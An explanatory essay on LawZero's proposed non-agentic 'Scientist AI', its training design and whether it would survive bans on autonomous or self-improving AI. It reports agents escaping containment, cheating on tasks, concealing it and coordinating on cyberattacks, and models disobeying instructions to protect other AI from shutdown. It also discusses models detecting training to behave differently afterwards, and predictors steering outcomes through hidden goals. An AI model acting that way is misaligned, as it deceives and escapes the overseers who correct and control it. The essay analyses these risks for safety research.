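# Could a non-agentic "Scientist AI" do alignment research under a ban on autonomous or self-improving AI?

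## Background: the proposal and the problem it might solve

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A growing share of it is now done by AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long chains of work with little supervision. They write and run the code for experiments, read the results and choose what to try next. Several proposals for regulating AI would ban such agents, along with AI that improves itself or other AI. Supporters expect such a ban to hold back dangerous systems, but it could also take away the tools that researchers now use to make AI safer.

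Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to hide it, and worked together on aims nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he regards autonomous agents as the central threat from AI and wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms. He also thinks there is another way to build highly capable AI, and he has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to try it.

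LawZero calls its proposed system Scientist AI. The trained core, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might estimate how likely a drug is to work given a set of trial results. A second trained part, the Explainer, proposes further statements that bear on the question, such as possible causes, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. Ordinary code around the two, called the scaffold, determines which answers to release and what to do with them. LawZero intends to train the Predictor to have no goals, chiefly by never rewarding it for what its answers bring about in the world. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview for general readers by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, compares the intended system to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way whoever is under the tree. The overview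 calls the Predictor the "estimator" and the Explainer the "generator".

If a system like that can do useful alignment research, a ban on agents need not bring the research to a halt.

### Agents, autonomy and self-improvement

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a system that chooses its outputs in order to bring about outcomes. The paper that introduced Scientist AI, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is mostly about generalist agents, which plan, act and pursue goals across almost everything that people can do. Fornasiere and colleagues break agency down further, into three ingredients that each come in degrees:

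- Affordances are the ways in which a system can act on the world. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code.
- Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences.

A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three of intelligence, affordances and goals. LawZero plans to build an intelligent system with few affordances and no goals.

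This is a sensible way to think about risk, but it doesn't give legislators a clear line to draw. A language model that only predicts text has no goals in this sense. But Fornasiere and colleagues point out that developers can easily give it goals through reinforcement learning (training by reward), training it to follow instructions, or just the code in which they embed it. So the same network can be close to harmless in one product and an agent in another.

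Autonomy is separate from having goals. A system is autonomous when it plans and acts without human approval at each significant step, so autonomy depends partly on how people run the system. A chess engine has a goal, but it isn't autonomous if a person must approve every move. Conversely, a script that automatically restarts a crashed computation has some autonomy but no real goal. Even a proof that the Predictor has no goals would therefore not settle whether a ban on autonomous AI applies, because a laboratory might connect it to other software and let the combined system run unattended.

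Self-improvement, in the narrow sense, means that an AI system makes itself more capable. The broader proposals also cover AI that improves other AI. This complicates alignment research in particular, because making a model more honest or more reliable at following instructions counts as improving it.

One example of this research is an experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues tested whether language models can detect tampering with their internal workings. While a model processed a passage of text, they disturbed its activations (the numbers that the network computes along the way) at one sentence. They either blanked out part of the activations, which imitates a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question about which sentence they had disturbed or which kind of disturbance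 they had used.

The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. All of them could easily detect and locate the tampering, often without error. Given labelled examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise. One model, Qwen3-32B, had some ability to name the kind of tampering correctly without examples, and it did better as the tampering grew stronger. When the researchers swapped the labels in the examples, its accuracy fell, which suggests that it already tended towards the correct names.

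The finding matters for alignment because developers use dropout in training, while noise sometimes enters when a model is in use. The researchers say models might have a signal that they are in training. A model could in principle use it to behave well during training and differently afterwards.

Somebody had to think of the question, write the code, run it on every model, come up with the swapped labels and judge what the results meant. An AI agent could now do most of this work, but under an autonomy ban a person would have to approve each significant step. A self-improvement ban might allow the experiment, since measuring a model does not improve it, but forbid the obvious next step of changing the training so that models can no longer tell when they are being trained.

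Scientist AI would have a narrower role. The researchers could ask it how probable it is, given the results, that the models detect the disturbance itself rather than respond to an accidental clue in the text. They could also ask which further check would be most likely to change that conclusion. People or other software would still have to write the code.

### Three intended uses

Bengio and colleagues propose three main uses for Scientist AI. Human scientists could use it to speed up discovery, in healthcare for example. Companies that deploy agents could use it as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and the action would go ahead only if the risk stayed within limits set by people. AI researchers could use it to help build still smarter AI, up to superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans), more safely than they could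 with agents. Bengio and colleagues consider agentic systems particularly dangerous for this last use.

Alignment research falls partly under the first use, since the proposal lists AI safety among the sciences the tool could accelerate, and partly under the third. The difference matters legally because helping a scientist interpret an experiment looks harmless under almost any rule, while helping to build a smarter AI, even carefully, is very nearly what a self-improvement ban is meant to prevent.

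Bengio and colleagues propose the guardrail as pragmatic risk management in case society goes ahead with powerful agents despite the danger. If everyone obeyed a ban on autonomous AI, the guardrail would be needed much less, though it could still check the proposals of agents that act only with human approval.

For researchers who might lose their agents, the paper's most important claim is that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, so scientific discovery does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. The authors add that a system can model agents, including humans, without being one. If both points hold, Scientist AI could help plan a study of a deceptive model without itself having any tendency to deceive. In 2025 these were arguments about a design, which the authors made without equations and had no finished system to test them on.

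### The difference from an "AI scientist"

"Scientist AI" is easily confused with "AI scientist". Researchers and journalists often use the second term for an autonomous research agent, which comes up with a hypothesis, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and drafts the paper. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released a system of this type in 2024 called The AI Scientist.

Scientist AI has nearly the opposite design. Its name refers to an idealised theorist who wants only to understand. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the system does not perform experiments and has no desire for new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If a laboratory assigned the tampering study to both systems, the autonomous agent would return a manuscript with code and results, while Scientist AI would return only a set of candidate explanations with a probability for each.

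That restraint makes Scientist AI appealing under a ban, but it is also the main reason to doubt its usefulness. Much of the labour that agents save in alignment research is writing and running code, which Scientist AI leaves to others.

### LawZero's funding and progress

Nearly everyone who wrote the 2025 paper had a post at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. LawZero also began there and launched in June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported initial donations of about $30 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation associated with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. It did not disclose the amount, but by then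 it had raised more than US$35 million in total, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero's press material also lists as donors the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that identified LawZero's line of work as a potential area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components of Scientist AI. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had jointly committed up to C$300 million.

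*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will go towards a larger international research team, an office in Berlin, and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, through a partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. The commitment, of up to $300 million, is several times what LawZero had raised in its first months. LawZero has said that it chose a non-profit structure to insulate itself from market and government pressures, but two governments are now set to be its largest known backers.

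So far LawZero has described much more than it has built. Fornasiere and colleagues write that much remains to be done and that the team is testing each component at increasing scales. LawZero's research page lists three publications: the 2025 paper, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and the tampering experiment, which used existing language models rather than a Scientist AI. According to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026), LawZero also has a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Even a rigorous safety case can rest on assumptions that only a working system can test.

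*How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic Be Giant article from November 2026, says that the first working products should appear in 2027 and that Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail. Starting with a guardrail makes sense for an organisation that wants to reduce the danger from agents already in use, but it is less useful to anyone who hopes to replace research agents soon. If a ban took effect in 2027, Scientist AI would probably not yet be ready to do much of those agents' work.

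### What a ban can turn on

Proposed bans differ in what triggers them, and whether they would cover Scientist AI depends heavily on the trigger. Scientist AI has the strongest case for exemption when the trigger is autonomy, because it answers questions and leaves every action to somebody else. When the trigger is self-improvement, its legality could also depend on the questions it is asked. The same Predictor might be lawful when it judges a medical hypothesis and unlawful when it judges a new training method.

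A limit on capability or computing power is harder for Scientist AI to satisfy, because it applies even to systems without goals. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, which gives LawZero a safety reason to do large training runs. A ban can also forbid a type of research, such as work towards superintelligence, whatever tools the researchers use. Bengio has joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence, which Riehl links to, but he and his co-authors also foresee helping to build it more safely as one use of Scientist AI.

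The proposal raises three separate questions. Would the finished system really be non-agentic, or could it acquire goals during training or through the code around it? Would it be useful to alignment researchers who still had to carry out the experiments? And would it be legal under the wording of a particular ban? The answers to the first and third may differ, because a large Predictor with no goals could exceed a legal limit on computing power, and a smaller one that had acquired goals unnoticed could pass every test the law set.

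## How the Predictor is trained and what it answers

Most of what an AI system can learn from is text written by people, and some of it is mistaken, out of date or meant to persuade. The Predictor is meant to learn from this text and still estimate the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's formal safety case, describes how this could work. One of its two main arguments is that the Predictor would be accurate.

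The pipeline rewrites the raw text to separate claims from facts, then trains the Predictor on the result. The Explainer is used for harder questions.

### Contextualization

LawZero calls the rewriting contextualization. Every record in the finished dataset is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven theorem. A communication act records that a particular person or organisation said something, along with the source, venue and date. In most cases the pipeline should default to a communication act.

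Adding a source to a false sentence turns it into a true statement about who said it. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it does not. Adding a source also turns text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", into a claim about the world, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called this step "truthification". (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has learned.) He would class even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. For example, the log files from LawZero's tampering experiment could presumably enter the dataset as factual observations, but the published paper, including its accuracy figures, would enter as something the researchers wrote.

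Bengio and colleagues have so far only listed requirements for contextualization, without a finished algorithm, and some of the sorting looks hard. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. That is surely true, but it is a conclusion scientists drew from decades of studies, not a measurement, a program's output or a theorem. Somebody has to decide when a conclusion is solid enough to count as fact, and Bengio and colleagues leave some of those decisions to the pipeline's designers. Very few conclusions in alignment research are as solid as the one about smoking, so a cautious designer would treat nearly all of them as claims.

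Sorting mistakes matter because the Predictor treats observations labeled factual as true. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare and suggest checking data quality and abstaining more often when the stakes are high. They don't rule out an attack on the contextualizing program. When a listener at Bengio's talk raised the danger of poisoned data, Bengio replied that developers would have to secure the pipeline and use the factual label only for data they were sure of.

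### The probability that training aims for

Q(y | x) stands for the Predictor's answer about a statement y, given a context x. Both x and y can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code. In LawZero's example, y is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions, so each answer depends only on the current x and y.

Training pushes Q towards a target, which the paper writes as

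Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ).

Dₙ is the contextualized dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities that the system starts from before it uses any data. Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating the prior on Dₙ. The dot stands for any statement.

The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe what causes what. Bengio and colleagues want it to be broad and neutral, for example by favouring models with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, each extra bit of description halves a model's starting probability, so a model whose description is ten bits longer than another's starts out about a thousand times less likely. It can only make up the difference by explaining the data better.

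To train Q, developers need a score, which the paper calls J, that measures how far Q is from Pₙ. J must be zero when Q matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. It must also not depend on what the answers cause in the world, a property LawZero calls consequence-invariance. The paper states these requirements but doesn't give a complete formula for J. LawZero's original 2025 proposal suggested building on generative flow networks, a family of methods for sampling explanations in proportion to their probability. At that time, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in specialised fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.

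The dataset stays fixed during a training run, but LawZero can add later experimental results to the next run's dataset. Researchers could use those results sooner by putting them into the context x, provided the results had also gone through contextualization.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a paper reports that a training method makes language models less deceptive. The numbers in this example are invented. Before anyone has seen the paper, the probability that the method works is 0.2, since most such ideas fail. If the method works, a report like this one appears with probability 0.8. If it doesn't work, one still appears with probability 0.3, perhaps because the researchers used a poor test or got lucky.

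The report could have come about in two ways:

- The method works and the paper reports it: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- The method doesn't work and the paper reports it anyway: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

These add up to 0.40, so the probability that the method works, given the report, is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40. This is twice what it was before the report, but the method probably still doesn't work.

Now suppose the dataset had recorded "the method reduces deception" as a fact. Its probability would be 1, and no later evidence could lower it. Say a second team fails to reproduce the result, which has probability 0.2 if the method works and 0.7 if it doesn't. This failure would lower a starting probability of 0.40 to 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. If the starting probability were 1, only a mistake by the second team or bad luck could explain the failure.

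Repetition can also cause errors. If twenty newsletters repeat the paper's claim, and would have done so whether or not it was true, they add no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.40. Fornasiere and colleagues describe an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would learn to generate that claim. With contextualized data, each repetition would mainly give the model more information about the people who make the claim.

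In the real system, the Predictor would have to learn figures like 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 from the data, including how often similar reports from similar sources have held up. That would be hard in a young field where few people publish failed replications.

### How this differs from a language model

Language models also assign probabilities, but to the words that might come next. Given the opening of a research abstract, a model may assign a high probability to the phrase "significantly reduces deceptive behaviour" because authors often write it, even if most of them are wrong.

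A chatbot asked how likely the claim is might answer "about 60%". It generates that answer as it does any other text, and it was trained to produce text that resembles what people write and satisfies users. This training doesn't guarantee that claims given 60% turn out true 60% of the time, although some models may be well calibrated in practice.

According to Bengio, the Predictor would give roughly the same answer as a language model when asked what someone would write, but when asked about a claim in the factual form, it would give the probability that the claim is true. For the method in the example, it might assign a high probability to "the authors will call this a success" and only 0.40 to "the method works".

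Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewriting preserves everything that makes language models capable, because contextualization adds labels to the text without removing anything. They also describe how to recover ordinary word prediction. For any unfinished sentence, one can form the statement "the continuation of this text begins with the word 'deception'", and do the same for every other possible next word. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements are the probabilities that a language model would have given.

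This shows that the information is still there in principle. But the argument starts from a Predictor that already approximates its target well, and barely addresses how hard it is to train one. Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and acknowledge that they have not verified empirically that current training methods meet it.

### Fast and slow answers

Bengio and colleagues give the Predictor two modes, named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between intuition (System 1) and deliberate reasoning (System 2). In the fast mode, the neural network takes a query and outputs a probability. These quick answers may contradict one another and may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

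The slow mode uses the Explainer, and goes like this:

1. The Explainer proposes a few latent statements, things nobody has observed directly, that bear on the question.
2. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and the system draws "true" or "false" for it accordingly.
3. The Predictor answers the original question with those values added to the context.
4. The system repeats this with other draws and averages the answers.

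In the example, the Explainer might propose the statement "the models could tell that they were being tested". Suppose the Predictor, given the report, assigns this a probability of 0.5. If it is true, the models may have behaved honestly only for the test, and the probability that the method works is 0.2. If it is false, the probability is 0.6. The overall probability that the method works is the weighted average, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40.

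If the fast mode had returned 0.55 for the same question, the two answers would be inconsistent, which the training objective is meant to penalise. The slow mode also shows the steps behind its answer. A researcher who thinks the models almost certainly recognised the test can see the figure of 0.5 and disagree with it, which would be much harder given only the final answer of 0.40.

The Explainer's choice of statements matters because a real Predictor makes errors, and a good intermediate statement can reduce them. Bengio and colleagues compare such a statement to a proof sketch, which can make someone more confident in a conjecture than a first impression would. With a perfect Predictor, the choice wouldn't matter, because every correct average comes to the same number.

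Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral, since the Predictor evaluates the Explainer's output. They liken this to systems in computer science where a trusted verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. But a verifier can only check what it receives. If the Explainer's output never includes the possibility that the models recognised the test, the slow answer may be no better than the fast one.

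### What Bengio and colleagues prove and what they assume

The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow strictly from its definitions. It proves two such results about accuracy, and both depend on successful training.

Bengio and colleagues show that the Predictor's confident mistakes become vanishingly rare as training continues. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor makes a confident mistake if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the true posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. The proof is short. Every confident mistake involves a gap of more than 0.05 between Q and Pₙ, and the paper assumes that gaps of any given size become rare across the questions people actually ask.

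The argument depends almost entirely on that assumption. The target is well defined, but that doesn't guarantee that a neural network will get close to it, and nobody has shown that training at this scale would. The Predictor could also remain badly overconfident on some rare questions. This is a particular concern in research, where the interesting questions are often unlike earlier ones.

The other result covers statements that follow with certainty from the observed data, such as the answer to a calculation. When the Predictor sorts these statements into true, false and unknown, its behaviour approaches that of the ideal posterior as data and computation grow. The proof again assumes that Q gets close to Pₙ.

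Even a Predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly could still give wrong answers. The posterior can be wrong when the data are misleading or incomplete, for instance if alignment researchers publish their successes but not their failures. The framework also assumes that some available causal model describes the world correctly, and that the mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. This seems safe for physics but less so for the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built yet.

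Two further assumptions are about meaning. The first is that the best explanations of what people say will rely mainly on facts about the world. If five laboratories report that a method works, the fact that it works can explain all five reports. Without that fact, each report needs its own explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the shorter explanation. This is reasonable, but the shorter explanation might be that all five laboratories used the same faulty test.

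The second is that words keep their intended meaning when the Predictor uses them for things it has never observed. I think this is the weakest point in the case for accuracy, and Bengio seems to agree that it is difficult.

When a listener asked him which part of the programme might be hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of these latent statements would drift.

### Opinions, shortcuts and hidden knowledge

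Drift is a worry because most of the training data is people's claims. Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, few training sentences would be marked as fact, but users would ask the Predictor for facts.

Whenever a query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among its latent statements. To explain why a paper reported a success, for example, the Predictor must estimate the probability that the success was real. This trains the Predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in fields where the dataset contains very few confirmed facts.

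But the network could come to treat "the claim is true" as meaning something like "experts would accept the claim", which also explains much of what people write. Bengio and colleagues reply that a distorted meaning should fit less well with how the statement relates to its paraphrases and translations, to claims that contradict it, and to direct measurements.

The reply is convincing where measurements regularly prove the experts wrong, but less so for a statement such as "this model intends to deceive its users". The paper classes intentions as unobservable, so the data would contain plenty of expert opinion about them but no direct measurements. Bengio suggests tests that compare how the Predictor and a normal language model use words. Such tests could catch gross misunderstandings, but they might miss a drift from truth towards human opinion, because the language model learned what words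 mean from human text.

This is a case of a more general problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021. A model may contain information that its answers don't reveal, for example because it has learned to answer as a human would. In LawZero's design, the Explainer puts its reasoning into words, and the Predictor's probabilities for those words determine the slow answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, since a network could hold information that never appears in a statement.

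Bengio expects that, with enough data and computation, people could trust a confident "true" or "false". He expects the worst remaining failure to be an "unknown" when the network could have answered, and argues that this is tolerable for safety. Someone deciding whether to allow a risky action can treat "unknown" as a no, but the answer is a bigger problem for a researcher trying to find out whether a model is deceptive, because it doesn't advance the research.

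A more basic objection is that nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Working out how likely it is that rain made the grass wet means considering sprinklers, snow and every other possible cause, and for open-ended statements about the world the list of possibilities is endless. Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their guarantees apply in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and in the meantime they recommend safety margins. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.05, an answer of 0.40 means that the posterior lies between 0.35 and 0.45. They leave measuring that error to future work, so nobody yet knows how wide the margins should be.

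### Experiments so far

LawZero's research page lists no experiment on contextualization, the Predictor or the Explainer, but Bengio and colleagues propose some. Testers could ask about the same claim twice, once as a fact and once as something a person said, and check that the answers differ in the right way. They could also check that probabilities stay consistent when a statement is translated or paraphrased, and that contradictory statements don't both get high probabilities.

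The closest outside evidence is *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested whether seven current language models give consistent answers when they reason through something unobserved. None of the models had any Scientist AI training. In one item, three sources with different track records had reported on whether a textile plant would close. Potash asked the models directly for the probability of closure. In separate calls, he asked how likely it was that one of the sources, a newspaper, was careful, and how likely closure was if the newspaper was careful or careless. The correct answers to these separate questions combine to give the correct probability of closure: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

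The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers within about two percentage points of their own averages. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them. Longer reasoning didn't predict better consistency.

The accuracy results were less encouraging for LawZero. Averaging over the unobserved possibilities, much as the slow mode does, came closer to the truth than the direct answer, which corresponds to the fast mode, in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Potash chose the intermediate statements himself, and a trained Explainer might choose more helpful ones, but LawZero still has to demonstrate the slow mode's benefit.

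When the gap between the two answers was large, however, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as big as when the gap was small. Scientist AI could make the same comparison to flag likely errors without knowing the right answer. It would miss some errors, because a model can be consistent and wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency, although some of that error came from having to guess what number Potash meant by words like "usually".

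### Fine-tuning first, training from scratch later

The original 2025 proposal contained two plans. In the short term, LawZero would fine-tune an existing frontier model (train it further on a narrower task) to generate explanatory hypotheses and estimate the risk of an action. In the long term, LawZero would train a new system from scratch towards the full Bayesian posterior.

Fine-tuning is quicker than training from scratch and starts from a model that has already learned a vast amount of science and code. But that model has also learned to imitate people, and its developers have usually trained it by reward as well. Training from scratch is meant to avoid both problems. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, but they would accept experiments on a fine-tuned one as evidence for the approach.

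Alignment researchers could therefore get a fine-tuned Predictor well before one trained from scratch. If it judged claims better than the original model, that would be good evidence that contextualized data and the new training objective work. It would not show that a Predictor trained from scratch can become as capable, and the fine-tuned version could still have goals from its earlier training.

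## Why the Predictor might have no goals, and where the argument is weak

According to Bengio, a fine-tuned Predictor could inherit goals from two stages of the original model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate text by people who had aims, and picks up the patterns that go with those aims. After reinforcement learning, it keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any task, so such a system may pursue these "instrumental goals" although nobody asked it to.

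In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he worries about both stages. He pointed to models that disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It is hard to see how that would earn a reward, but humans often protect others like themselves.

LawZero wants to block both routes. Contextualization should lead the Predictor to explain human aims instead of copying them, and consequence-invariance should remove any reward for influencing the world.

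### Limiting affordances and goals

LawZero keeps one of the three ingredients of agency, intelligence, and restricts the other two, affordances and goals. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should remove most of the danger. They restrict two for redundancy because agency comes in degrees.

The Predictor can only output a number, and nearly every question has exactly one correct answer, the posterior probability. The exception is a question whose premises contradict each other or the data. The correct probability is then zero divided by zero, so every answer fits the training objective equally well, and a hidden goal could determine which one the Predictor gives. Bengio and colleagues want to detect and reject such questions. A real Predictor would have some leeway on ordinary questions too, because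 its answers are approximate. An answer of 0.42 when the posterior is 0.40 does little harm, but thousands of small errors in the same direction could change what people decide.

Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires persistent memory to keep track of it, and the Predictor has none. This protects less than it seems to, because a goal can be stored in the network's fixed weights while the query supplies all the necessary information about the current situation. A chess engine, for example, can play well from the current position alone, with no memory of earlier moves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, and they suggest not mentioning the AI in queries. That isn't possible for guardrail queries, which are about what would happen if the Predictor's own answer were sent out.

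In *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critic on LessWrong likes the three-part scheme but thinks that enough intelligence can easily lead to the other two ingredients, affordances and goals. For instance, a clever enough system could gain affordances by persuading people to act for it. But it would still need a reason to persuade them, so the case for safety depends mostly on keeping goals out.

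### Training that ignores consequences

Under consequence-invariance, developers may not reward, penalise or select the Predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people act on its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast that a drug will save lives or that a model will deceive its users. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues apply the rule to the training score, the procedure that adjusts the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

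A laboratory could easily break LawZero's rule by accident when choosing which version of the Predictor to keep. Suppose it trains five Predictors, lets its researchers use all of them for a month, and keeps the one whose users got the most done. It might keep a Predictor that made people overconfident. The laboratory would have unintentionally selected for influence over people. Under LawZero's rule, it would have to choose by fit to the fixed dataset.

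Even a reward for accuracy is dangerous if it depends on future events. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers thought the only way to train an oracle, an AI that just answers questions, was to reward good predictions through reinforcement learning. An oracle trained that way could lie now to get more computing power later. It could also make the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by getting rid of the people in it. The Predictor would train only on past data, so it would gain nothing in training by making the future easier to predict.

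The Predictor must still be able to forecast, and one way to train it for that, which Bengio and colleagues suggest, is to split the training score into two parts. One part measures how well the Predictor explains the data, and the other measures whether its forecasts follow from those explanations. A block in the training code would stop errors in the forecasts from altering the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

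The Predictor's answers could still affect training indirectly, since records of their consequences may enter the next run's dataset. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current training run gives no reward for manipulating later data. That is true, but developers would still have to avoid choosing between successive generations of the Predictor based on each generation's effects.

### The random-walk example

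Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance mathematically by swapping possible futures. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, a Predictor with no preference between them should give the same answer when they are swapped in the question.

They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along the whole numbers each turn. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next step will go right. If that number is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is correct.

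A Predictor with a hidden preference for z = 10 could publish a 0.75 probability of a right step whenever the marker is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Starting from 0, the marker would drift right by half a step per turn on average and reach 10 after about 20 turns. The Predictor would still pass a calibration test, because right steps would happen as often as it predicts.

Consequence-invariance does rule this Predictor out. Left and right are mirror images here, and the prior favours neither, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

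Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The steering Predictor publishes 0.75 at both z = 5 and z = −5, because both are below 10. But since it publishes 0.75 at 5, it would have to publish 0.25 at −5. Any pull to the right at one position requires an equal pull to the left at the mirror position, and no pull at 0.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to the example. First, a target at 0 gets no protection, because 0 is its own mirror image. A Predictor that publishes 0.25 at 5 and 0.75 at −5 satisfies the equation and still drives the marker towards 0 from both sides. Second, the protection depends on the number of symmetries. For each outcome that a Predictor might favour, there must be alternatives that were equally likely beforehand and that the Predictor's query language can express. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how strong the protection is in general.

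In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring and the marker starts at a random place, so no position differs from any other and an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any of them. Real goals are rarely this symmetrical. A future in which a laboratory keeps relying on its Predictor, for example, has no obvious mirror image that was equally likely and otherwise the same, so it may be more like the unprotected target at 0.

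The result also depends on the prior. The example assumes that all the forecasts the Predictor might publish are equally likely beforehand. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the Predictor publishing the forecasts that lead to 10, those forecasts would match the posterior and count as invariant.

Finally, LawZero requires only that training treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike. It can't require the Predictor itself to be invariant from the start, because a random network makes lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues say the training requirement is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour, and they leave to future work exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

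### Forecasts that change the future

Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for a forecast that changes what it forecasts. The random walk is an artificial case, and Bengio's real-world example is an election. If voters trusted an AI enough to vote for whichever candidate it predicted would win, it could predict either one and be right.

Drawing on earlier work about oracles, Bengio and colleagues explain that an oracle's users act on its answers, so it affects the world through them even if it can do nothing but answer. This worried people before LawZero existed. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to control and use an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), and Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke returned to the subject in *Good and safe uses of AI oracles* (2017). Work on oracles has typically tried to contain a superintelligence that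 already exists, whereas LawZero hopes to train a system that never develops preferences.

But a system without preferences still has to give some answer when several would be accurate once published. Suppose a funder asks how likely it is that most laboratories will adopt a new alignment method within a year, and everyone in the field will read the answer. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that publishing 0.10 would reduce funding and make the true probability 0.10, while publishing 0.80 would lead laboratories to rush to try the method and make it 0.80. Publishing 0.50 would draw enough attention to raise the probability to 0.65, so that answer would be wrong. Requiring accuracy therefore rules out 0.50 but doesn't determine whether the Predictor publishes 0.10 or 0.80.

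Bengio and colleagues deal with this by treating the release of an answer as an intervention, meaning an action that changes the world. For each answer that the scaffold might release, it asks the Predictor a separate question, such as "If 0.80 were published, how likely would adoption be?" Each of these questions has only one correct answer. A released answer q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

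Q̃ stands for the answer that people see, and "do" marks it as an action rather than evidence. Publishing an answer of 0.80 may change what laboratories do next, but it is not evidence that the method worked in past experiments. During training, the Predictor receives no signal from the consequences of a released answer.

In the example, 0.10 and 0.80 both satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses between them using a rule that people wrote and can audit, such as taking the answer with the lower risk of harm. If no answer is consistent, the scaffold can release the closest one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal answer about the future.

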